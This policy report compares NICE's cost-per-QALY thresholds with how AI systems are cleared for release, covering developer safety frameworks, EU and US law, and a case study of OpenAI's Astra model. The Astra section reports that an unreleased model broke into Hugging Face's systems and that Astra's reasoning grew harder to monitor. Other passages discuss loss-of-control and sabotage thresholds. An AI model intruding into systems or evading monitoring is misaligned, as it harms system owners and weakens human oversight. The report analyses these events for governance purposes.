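# NICE's variable cost-effectiveness thresholds as a precedent for setting different deployment bars for different AI harms

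## What NICE decides and what an AI deployment bar decides

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is the public body that decides which new treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England must pay for. The government created it in 1999 and keeps it at arm's length from the health department. NICE makes these decisions mainly through technology appraisals, in which an independent committee studies the evidence on a medicine, or sometimes a device or diagnostic test, compares its cost and effects with those of current care, and recommends for or against it.

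When NICE recommends a treatment, regulations require the NHS to fund it, normally within three months, according to NICE's manual for committees (NICE 2022, last updated March 2026). NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, or around 70 a year. If NICE rejects a medicine, the NHS will not routinely buy it, but the medicine remains legal and patients who can afford it can still pay privately.

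Before a company can market a medicine in Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has to license it. The MHRA assesses whether the medicine is of good quality, whether it works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. A NICE committee then considers whether the medicine is worth its price, and does not normally recommend any use outside the terms of the licence. An AI deployment bar is closer to the licence than to NICE's appraisal, because it governs whether a system may be deployed, not whether it is worth paying for.

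### The QALY and the ICER

NICE has to compare a cancer drug that adds a few months of life with a migraine drug that doesn't extend life but makes it much more bearable. It does this with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is equal to one year of life in full health. Analysts give each state of health a score called a utility, where 0 is death and 1 is full health, and multiply it by the number of years a patient spends in that state. Two years at a utility of 0.5 therefore make one QALY.

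Patients fill in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Members of the public say in separate surveys how much each kind of problem matters to them, and a statistical model built on those surveys, the "value set", converts a patient's answers into a utility score.

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings, compared with current care. *NICE's Cost-Effectiveness Threshold* (Badano, John and Junghans, 2017) gives an example in which the standard treatment for a terminal cancer costs £10,000 and extends life by six months, while a new one costs £15,000 and extends it by twelve. The extra £5,000 buys half a year, so if those months count at full quality, the ICER is £10,000 per QALY. If the patients are quite ill during the extra months,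 with a utility of 0.5, the same £5,000 buys only a quarter of a QALY and the ICER doubles to £20,000.

NICE's thresholds are limits on this ratio. A medicine can cost much more than £30,000 a year and still pass, because only the difference from current care counts. NICE has had to correct the common belief that the thresholds cap what the NHS may spend on one patient in a year. A medicine fails when its price is high and its benefit small. Kadcyla, a drug for late-stage breast cancer, cost around £90,000 for a fourteen-month course and offered up to six more months of life. Badano and colleagues put its ICER at about £160,000 per QALY, and NICE turned it down in 2015, to considerable public anger.

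The utilities can matter more than the threshold. NICE has calculated them with a value set that dates from surveys in the early 1990s, and in August 2026 it confirmed that it would adopt a new one. Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), written for the ABPI, the drug industry's British trade association, describes the change. The evidence review in NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) includes a recalculation of 39 past decisions with the new scores. ICERs for cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. For non-cancer medicines that improve quality of life but don't extend life, such as treatments for migraine or psoriasis, ICERs rose by a median of 59%.

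Total QALYs rose in every appraisal in that sample, for old and new treatments alike. We would expect this if the new value set scores poor health less harshly than the old one, because extra months in poor health would then count for more and relief from it would count for less. The sample was small and the researchers hand-picked the cases, so the percentages are rough. Still, at the median change, the ICER of a migraine drug would rise from £20,000 to about £32,000, a bigger shift than any the government has made to the standard threshold.

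### The thresholds

A NICE committee compares a treatment's ICER with a range rather than a single cutoff. If the ICER is below the range, the committee normally recommends the treatment, as long as it trusts the estimate. If the ICER is within the range, the committee must consider how certain the evidence is and whether the QALYs have missed some benefit. Above the range, the NICE manual requires an "increasingly stronger case". Special rules raise what the NHS will pay for particular groups of patients.

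| Rule | In force | Cost per QALY normally accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard threshold, old level | 2004 to March 2026 | £20,000 to £30,000 |
| Standard threshold, current level | Since April 2026 | £25,000 to £35,000 |
| End-of-life criteria, for life-extending treatments for people expected to die within two years | 2009 to 2022 | About £50,000 |
| Severity modifier, for patients who lose much of their future health | Since 2022 | Standard threshold, with QALYs multiplied by 1.2 or 1.7; at the current level this equals £30,000 to £42,000, or £42,500 to £59,500 |
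| Highly specialised technologies (HST), for very rare diseases | Since 2017 | £100,000 to £300,000 |

If the severity modifier counts each QALY as 1.7, the committee treats an ICER of £59,500 as if it were £35,000. Under the old standard threshold of £30,000, the same multiplier raised the limit to £51,000, almost exactly the limit under the earlier end-of-life criteria.

NICE wrote the standard threshold range into its methods guide in 2004, but outside analysts had identified it from the pattern of NICE's decisions two or three years earlier. The range then stayed the same until the government announced the current increase on 1 December 2025. NICE expects the extra £5,000 to result in three to five more medicines being recommended a year.

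The highest price per QALY that NICE accepts for very rare diseases is twelve times the bottom of its standard range. This is a large difference, but only about one order of magnitude.

### What a deployment bar is

NICE's remit covers diagnostics and digital technologies as well as drugs, so it already includes some AI. NICE could appraise a program that looks for tumours in scans as it would any other test, although for now it does not apply the severity multipliers to such products and leaves its committees to weigh severity in discussion. The appraisal would decide whether the NHS should pay for the program, not whether anyone may release it. For most AI systems, NICE has no part in either decision.

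A deployment bar is the condition an AI system must meet before release to everyone or to a given group of users. The developer usually applies one first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the "go/no-go decisions" that developers of the most capable general-purpose models make before a large training run or a release. It distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or blocks release, regardless of how likely misuse is. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself. For example, it might prohibit a system from raising the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

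Releasing any AI model means accepting some risk, even if nobody quantifies it. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company whose release of a model raises by 0.01% the risk that somebody with bad intentions obtains a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. That increase corresponds to NICE's pounds per QALY, because it is what the company accepts in order to release the model.

Governments also apply bars. The European Union's AI Act bans some practices. In Britain, the MHRA regulates AI that counts as a medical device, and a national commission has recommended giving the agency stronger enforcement powers, according to the September 2026 government announcement *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. A regulator can also bar one use of a system without restricting the rest. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)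 proposes disallowing AI in certain applications where estimates of the risk are very uncertain, before the risk becomes critical. It gives healthcare and lending as examples of high-impact areas.

The harms that a bar might guard against differ enormously in size and in who suffers them. Six categories cover most of the ground:

- Everyday errors. A chatbot gets a date wrong, a transcription tool drops a "not", a booking program crashes. Each failure is usually small and often reversible, but there are a great many of them.
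- Discrimination. A system that helps to select tenants, borrowers or job applicants treats members of some group worse without good reason. The people it harms may never learn that software had a part in the decision.
- Harm to vulnerable users. Children, or people in a mental health crisis, can come to serious harm from a conversation that would leave most adults untouched.
- Cyberattack. Criminals or states use a system to find weaknesses in software and break into networks, including those that run hospitals or power supplies.
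- Biological weapons. A system gives someone the knowledge or practical help they lacked to obtain a dangerous pathogen and spread it.
- Loss of control. An AI system evades the people responsible for it and causes large-scale harm on its own account.

The categories overlap in places, since a wrong answer about a drug dose starts as an everyday error but can become a serious harm if a patient acts on it. The distinction still matters for a deployment bar because users can often notice and correct everyday errors, whereas most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic would never have used the system that made it possible.

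### Different prices and different risks

If society accepts different prices for different health gains, may it also accept different levels of risk for different AI harms and benefits? Prices and risks are more closely related than they seem, because the NHS budget is fixed and paying more for one group's medicine means less care for other patients. The British government also uses QALYs outside medicine. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) describes their use in choosing between regulatory options as well as spending options, and discusses transport, tobacco and alcohol.

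Safety regulators already set different limits for different dangers, and Koessler and colleagues collect several examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million, which leaves a hundredfold range between the two limits. American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons because they are more vulnerable.

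AI still has no widely agreed criteria for when a risk goes from acceptable to intolerable, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Koessler and colleagues break the problem into three choices: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty about any of these. NICE has had to make versions of these choices about medicines, in public and in writing, for more than twenty years.

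However, the comparison with NICE is this report's own, because no published proposal for AI appears to use NICE as its model. The two closest each share one feature with it. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (May 2026) recommends approval thresholds for health AI that vary with the type of technology and its clinical use, and that take the risks of current care as the point of comparison. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) uses QALYs to ask how much risk of catastrophe people alive today should accept to gain AI far beyond human ability.

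The word "severity" can be confusing here because it has two meanings, which support opposite changes to a limit. Severity of need is how badly off people are before a treatment or AI system helps them, which is NICE's reason for relaxing the limit on what the NHS will pay. Severity of harm is how bad the damage from a treatment or AI system could be, which is a reason to tighten the limit on what anyone may release.

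Bostrom's paper illustrates the danger of confusing the two decisions. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In its model, giving extra weight to people who are worse off, as NICE's severity modifier does, strengthens the case for speed. If nothing else limits the risk, this kind of weighting lowers the bar furthest for whichever system promises the most to people in the greatest need, and that may also be the system whose failure would do the most damage.

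## How AI systems are cleared for release today

No public body clears a general-purpose AI model for release the way the MHRA licenses a medicine. The developer decides, following a safety framework it wrote itself, and a few laws either forbid particular uses or require the developer to publish its reasoning. Deployment bars already vary by type of harm. The leading developers test their models for the ability to help build a biological weapon and put extra safeguards on any that have it, whereas a model that gets dates wrong can still be released. But these bars don't specify how much risk is acceptable, which would be the counterpart of NICE's threshold in pounds per QALY.

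### What the companies' frameworks cover

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its safety framework in September 2023, and other companies followed. Each framework lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight include conditions for halting development.

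Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest publicly available models, but they don't track the same harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, governs the company's decisions about models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practice fits new laws.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
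| Biological and chemical weapons | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | High and Critical levels | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No threshold of its own | High and Critical levels | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | High and Critical levels | Yes |
| AI that sabotages or escapes control | Yes | Tier in the governance framework only | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold of its own | Tier in the governance framework only | Yes |

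Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic maintains its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) and security controls to prevent theft of the model.

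The second threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise design such a weapon. At this level, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic will not promise to meet that standard while its competitors do not.

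The other two thresholds concern what AI systems might do inside the companies and governments that rely on them. One covers systems with enough access and independence to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The other covers automated research, and a model would meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also meet it if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

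OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels for each harm it tracks. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risk. At the Critical level, the risk must also be sufficiently minimised during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. In biology, a model is roughly at the High level if it helps novices make known threats, and at the Critical level if it helps experts create new ones. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

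Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further precautions. In April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". This is about as close as any of the three comes to stating a principle for tiered bars. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April version, welcomed the new levels but criticised the framework's reliance on the company's internal judgment.

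Everyday errors, discrimination and harm to vulnerable users mostly fall outside these documents. Developers measure some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its main models, has sections on false statements, health advice, users under 18 and conversations about mental health. But the *Preparedness Framework* sets no High or Critical level for any of these. A company might still delay a model that did badly on them, but it hasn't said in advance how bad the results would have to be.

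### Capability thresholds and the missing number

All these levels are capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because they directly limit what we care about. But nobody can yet estimate the chance of harm reliably. An AI lab can test whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus. To estimate the probability of an attack, it would also need to know how many people want to carry one out, how many of them would use the model, and where they would fail without its help.

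Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. The company first decides how much risk it will accept, then works out which capability would bring the risk to that level, and bases its decisions mainly on the capability threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept at most a 0.1 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. If its analysts think that ten groups a year make a serious attempt, the company can accept a model that raises each group's chance of success by up to about 0.01 percentage points. Experts then judge what kind of help would raise the chance by that much, such as finding out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, and the company sets its capability threshold just below that level of help.

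The intermediate estimates in this calculation might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the calculation would still let critics challenge the company's reasoning. A critic could argue that there are a hundred such groups rather than ten, or that 0.1 percentage points is far too high. A critic who sees only a capability threshold can't tell whether the company is tolerant of risk or just optimistic about the number of attackers.

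None of the three companies has published the first number. Under Anthropic's policy, developers should make a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI requires risks to be "sufficiently" small, and Google DeepMind makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". When Anthropic introduced its regular risk reports in February 2026, it described them as quantifying risk across its models. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses words to express likelihood in its main claims about misalignment. For example, it describes severe misalignment that pervades a model unnoticed as "very unlikely", which one reader might take to mean one in twenty and another one in ten thousand.

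The gap goes well beyond these three. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that matched the best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies defined a quantitative risk tolerance or said which capabilities would make them pause development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, but neither has added a probability.

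A reasonable objection to demanding a risk threshold is that the chance of disaster isn't fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and safeguard their models. That is true, but a risk threshold applies to whatever risk remains after the safeguards, so a developer could still use it to decide when to stop adding them.

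The companies also can't avoid the three value judgments that Koessler and colleagues identified, and their conduct gives some idea of their answers:

- **Harms against benefits.** Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The policy doesn't say how much benefit justifies how much risk.
- **The cost of precautions.** In August 2026 OpenAI put the cost of its new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and paid it. It hasn't said what cost would have been too high.
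- **Uncertainty.** OpenAI tightened security for one model when it could no longer rule out a Critical capability, before it had confirmed one. Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.2 model on the judgment that the model did not meet the automated research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Capability thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research in July 2026, saying that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the new version, AI progress that is steady or slowing does not count, even if it would have been slower without AI.

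In November, METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic bases this decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed in current models.

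A NICE committee and a company can also disagree about an ICER, often by a lot, but both know what figure it has to fall below. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a line had been crossed. They agreed that the risk was low, but there was no published figure for how low it needed to be.

### The legal tiers

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI mainly by use. Its strictest category is a list of banned practices, most of which have been illegal since February 2025. They include social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, and most uses of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ban on social scoring applies even if a system is accurate or popular.

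The EU has since added a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The next tier covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers, mark exams or control critical infrastructure. Most of the discrimination cases in the previous section fall into this tier. Developers may sell these systems if they manage the risks, keep records, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but sets no numerical limit.

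The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and machinery. A lower tier of uses carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act sets no special bar for most remaining uses, including most of those that produce everyday errors.

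The strictness of these tiers depends on a system's benefits as well as the size of the harm it could cause. A nudification app can do terrible damage to the person in the picture, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions, and the EU has not banned models that know a great deal about viruses. Such models have many good uses, while a nudification app has almost none, so lawmakers could ban the app without deciding how much benefit to give up to prevent a given amount of harm.

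The Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Because the code requires all four, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a tier for each, including loss of control and manipulation, which have no levels in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) presents the newer framework as its response to the code and to California's law.

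The code requires a company to define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company must also explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. This is the closest thing in law to a tiered deployment bar for catastrophic harms, although the company still chooses what level of risk is acceptable.

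The numbers in American state laws describe the size of the harm rather than its probability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for dealing with such risks.

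New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

SB 53 sets thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that determine which dangers a developer must write about. The implied figure of $20 million per casualty is not a price in NICE's sense, because the law counts a serious injury the same as a death and nothing suggests that legislators meant to set an exchange rate between casualties and money. SB 53 also sets no limit on the probability of such an incident, so a developer could publish an estimate of 1% a year, and that estimate alone would not bar it from releasing the model.

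The *Preparedness Framework* is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a much higher threshold than California's. An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic in California but not as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

### The Astra case

OpenAI's Astra is the best recent test of whether a company's bar limits what it does. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in this model, which was still in development. No OpenAI model had reached that level before. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

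OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. The company also required stronger isolation for any work involving Astra. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs remained paused until they met the new standard, while those that already met it continued.

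Astra was only part of the reason for the pause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is hard to say how much that embarrassment contributed to the pause.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, in expert-led tests, the model found such flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks. InfoQ also reported that it had become substantially harder to monitor the model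 through its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitoring system examines among other things.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia NEWS (2026), OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations, restricted the model's cyber abilities to defensive work, and made the stronger functions available in stages. An improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

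This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rules. A model rated Critical could always be released with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI spent time and a good deal of computing power on them. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard, specified the safeguards, judged them sufficient and released the product. It also announced on 18 August, between the first warning and the release, that it would revise the framework.

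The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published an independent test of both models on 1 December, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Specialists had reviewed the network for security, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, whereas an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both models.

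The test strongly confirms the capability but is much weaker evidence of the risk of the release. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with either model. As Thesis9 points out, the simulated network also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. To judge the release, we would need to know how often determined criminals get past the safeguards and how much damage they then do. We would also need a limit to compare the answer with, which OpenAI hasn't published.

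That uncertainty also burdens people who never chose to use Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its policy commits it to delay in only two situations, and both depend on how far ahead or how careful its competitors are. In all other cases, the company decides whether to pause and when to end the pause.

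## The standard threshold and the fixed budget behind it

NICE decides which treatments the NHS must fund but has no say over the size of the NHS budget. When it recommends a drug that costs more than current care, local health services have to find the extra money in their existing budgets. They may lengthen a waiting list, leave a nursing post empty or put off opening a clinic, and the health that other patients lose as a result is the drug's opportunity cost.

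The threshold is meant to reflect this loss. Suppose patients would lose one QALY in total if the NHS cut its other spending by £20,000. A new drug that adds one QALY for an extra £15,000 would then do more good than the care it displaces, and a drug that adds one QALY for an extra £30,000 would do less.

Many people would value a year of healthy life at far more than £20,000, and British government guidance puts the value of a QALY at £60,000, according to Lomas, Ochalek and Faria in *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*. That may be a good reason to give the NHS more money, but it doesn't help NICE divide up a fixed amount. The higher value applies equally to the QALYs gained by patients who get a new treatment and the QALYs lost by patients whose operations are postponed, so it doesn't change the comparison between them.

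### Net health benefit

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care...*, turn this reasoning into a formula:

Net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

If the threshold accurately measures what the NHS gives up, dividing the extra cost by the threshold gives the QALYs that the same money would have produced elsewhere in the NHS. The table applies the formula to two drugs that each add one QALY, one for an extra £40,000 and the other for an extra £24,000.

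| Cost of one QALY elsewhere in the NHS | Net health benefit of the £40,000 drug | Net health benefit of the £24,000 drug |
|---|---|---|
| £35,000 | −0.14 QALYs | +0.31 QALYs |
| £25,000 | −0.60 QALYs | +0.04 QALYs |
| £15,000 | −1.67 QALYs | −0.60 QALYs |

The £40,000 drug reduces the nation's health at all three values. At £15,000, other patients lose 2.67 QALYs for each one that the drug adds. The £24,000 drug has an ICER below NICE's current range of £25,000 to £35,000, so a committee would normally recommend it. But if the NHS can produce a QALY for £15,000, recommending this drug also reduces the nation's health.

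### Where the £20,000 to £30,000 range came from

NICE accepts in its manual that the highest acceptable ICER should equal the opportunity cost of the care that a new treatment displaces. But nobody had measured that cost when NICE adopted its original range. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) traces the range to "deliberative judgement" in NICE's early years, and Lomas and colleagues trace it to NICE's past decisions. Basing the range on past decisions is rather circular, because committees then used it to judge whether later decisions were reasonable.

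In 2008 the House of Commons Health Committee complained that the threshold had no basis in empirical research and was "not directly related to the budget". Drug companies and patient groups had told the committee that NICE should be more generous. Some primary care trusts, the local bodies that then paid for most NHS care, were already struggling to afford what NICE recommended.

One way to find the true figure would be to look at what local managers cut when money is short. Researchers tried this with six trusts, as Claxton and colleagues report. They could easily identify services the trusts had started, stopped or postponed, but the trusts had made these choices on clinical grounds or because of the overall cost, not on the basis of cost-effectiveness analysis. The researchers concluded that it would be hard to derive a threshold even from a much larger study of this kind.

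### The York estimate

Claxton's team, based mainly at the University of York, took a statistical approach instead. England had 152 primary care trusts, and each recorded its spending in 23 disease categories, such as cancer or circulatory disease. Some trusts spent more than others, so the team could estimate how many deaths the extra spending prevented.

Places with sicker people tend to get more money and also have more deaths, so simply comparing spending with deaths would have been misleading. The team adjusted for local need and used instrumental variables. These were social and economic characteristics of an area that predict how much its trust spends, and the team assumed they affect deaths only through that spending.

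The calculation then had four steps:

1. Estimate how trusts divide a small change in their total budget among the 23 categories.
2. Estimate how the change in spending affects deaths in the 11 categories with usable mortality data.
3. Convert deaths prevented into years of life, and then into QALYs, with an allowance for care that makes patients' lives better without extending them.
4. Extend the result to the 12 categories without mortality data.

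The team's central estimate was £12,936 per QALY, using spending from 2008. They put the probability that the true figure was below £20,000 at 89%, and below £30,000 at 97%. They also thought their central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, partly because trusts under financial pressure lost more health for each pound they went without, and a costly NICE recommendation puts trusts under that kind of pressure.

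Claxton and colleagues examined ranibizumab, a drug for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Before the manufacturer agreed a discount, the drug would have cost the NHS up to £80 million a year. At £12,936 per QALY, other patients would have lost 6,184 QALYs as a result, with 411 additional deaths, mostly from circulatory, respiratory and gastrointestinal disease and cancer. Nobody could have identified those 411 people, whereas the patients who stood to gain from ranibizumab knew who they were.

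The Department of Health and Social Care now uses £15,000 per QALY, a figure derived from the York estimate, to assess the impact of its own policies. But the government refused to apply that figure to vaccines, according to *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*, and NICE never adopted it for drugs.

### Twenty years of new drugs

If the York estimate is roughly right, NICE has been recommending many drugs that take more health from other patients than they provide. Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health...*, tried to estimate the total health lost. For 183 drugs that NICE had recommended, they collected the costs and QALYs from its appraisals and used sales data to estimate how many patients had received each one.

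About 19.8 million patients had received the drugs, gaining 3.75 million QALYs at an added cost to the NHS of £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, spending that money on existing services would have produced 5 million QALYs, so the net effect was a loss of 1.25 million. Cancer drugs accounted for a loss of 870,000 QALYs, while drugs for infections produced a large net gain. The extra costs would have had to be a median of 42% lower for the whole group to have done no net harm.

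These figures mean that the NHS could have done more good by spending the money elsewhere, not that the drugs harmed the people who took them. That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of £15,000 per QALY. At £20,000 per QALY, the £75.1 billion would have produced 3.76 million QALYs elsewhere, almost exactly what the drugs produced. At £30,000, the loss of 1.25 million QALYs becomes a gain of the same size.

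### Objections to the estimates

When the York team first published its work, the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation that receives funding from the drug industry's trade association, found "much to admire" in the approach but disputed many of its details (OHE, 2013). OHE (2015) argued that a shortage of data had forced the team to make many strong assumptions. This isn't only the industry's view. *NICE's Cost-Effectiveness Range* calls the York work "pathbreaking" but treats its assumptions as a guide to the research still needed.

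One of these assumptions makes a large difference to the estimate. The team estimated each disease category separately, and the predicted changes in spending added up to less than the change in the total budget. To close the gap, the team scaled up all the spending changes by a factor of 1.38. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (2023), by economists at Imperial College London and OHE, reports that the estimate without this adjustment is £18,317, and that several other plausible sets of assumptions would put it between £20,000 and £30,000.

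The same critique points out that the 89% probability covers the statistical uncertainty in the link between spending and deaths, but not the uncertainty in turning deaths into QALYs or in extending the result to 12 disease categories with no mortality data. The York team was therefore less certain than the percentage suggests.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that later studies using different data and methods also found figures well below £20,000. But several of those studies share authors with the original and convert deaths into QALYs in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even so, £18,317 is well below the bottom of NICE's current range, and the critics have shown only that the NHS might pay more than £20,000 for a QALY at the margin.

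Another objection is that new drugs may not displace other care. *Opportunity costs and local health service spending decisions*, a study of health boards in Wales, found it "questionable" to assume that the boards' budgets are fixed and fully used, and that boards can't pay for new treatments by becoming more efficient. If a board can absorb the cost of a drug by wasting less, other patients lose less than the formula implies. But the board could have spent those savings on something else.

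Those who want a higher threshold often cite inflation, because NICE left its old range unchanged while prices rose. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that the threshold measures how much health the NHS gets for its money, which needn't change with prices. Between 2007 and 2008, for example, NHS spending rose by 6% while the York team's estimate of the cost per QALY fell by 5%, although the team warned against reading much into small differences between years.

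Defenders of high drug prices also argue that the losses are temporary, because prices fall when patents expire. Naci and colleagues tested this and found that the price falls made little difference, partly because only 35 of the 183 drugs had cheaper copies by 2020. But NICE published more than half of the appraisals in their sample in 2015 or later. Some of those drugs may be cheap for decades after the study period, and the results exclude the health they will produce then.

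### What could serve as a budget for AI?

No fixed budget limits the total risk that AI companies can take. If OpenAI accepts a 0.01% chance of disaster from one of its models, that doesn't reduce the risk Google can accept from its own. Every company can accept the same risk, and the public bears the combined risk.

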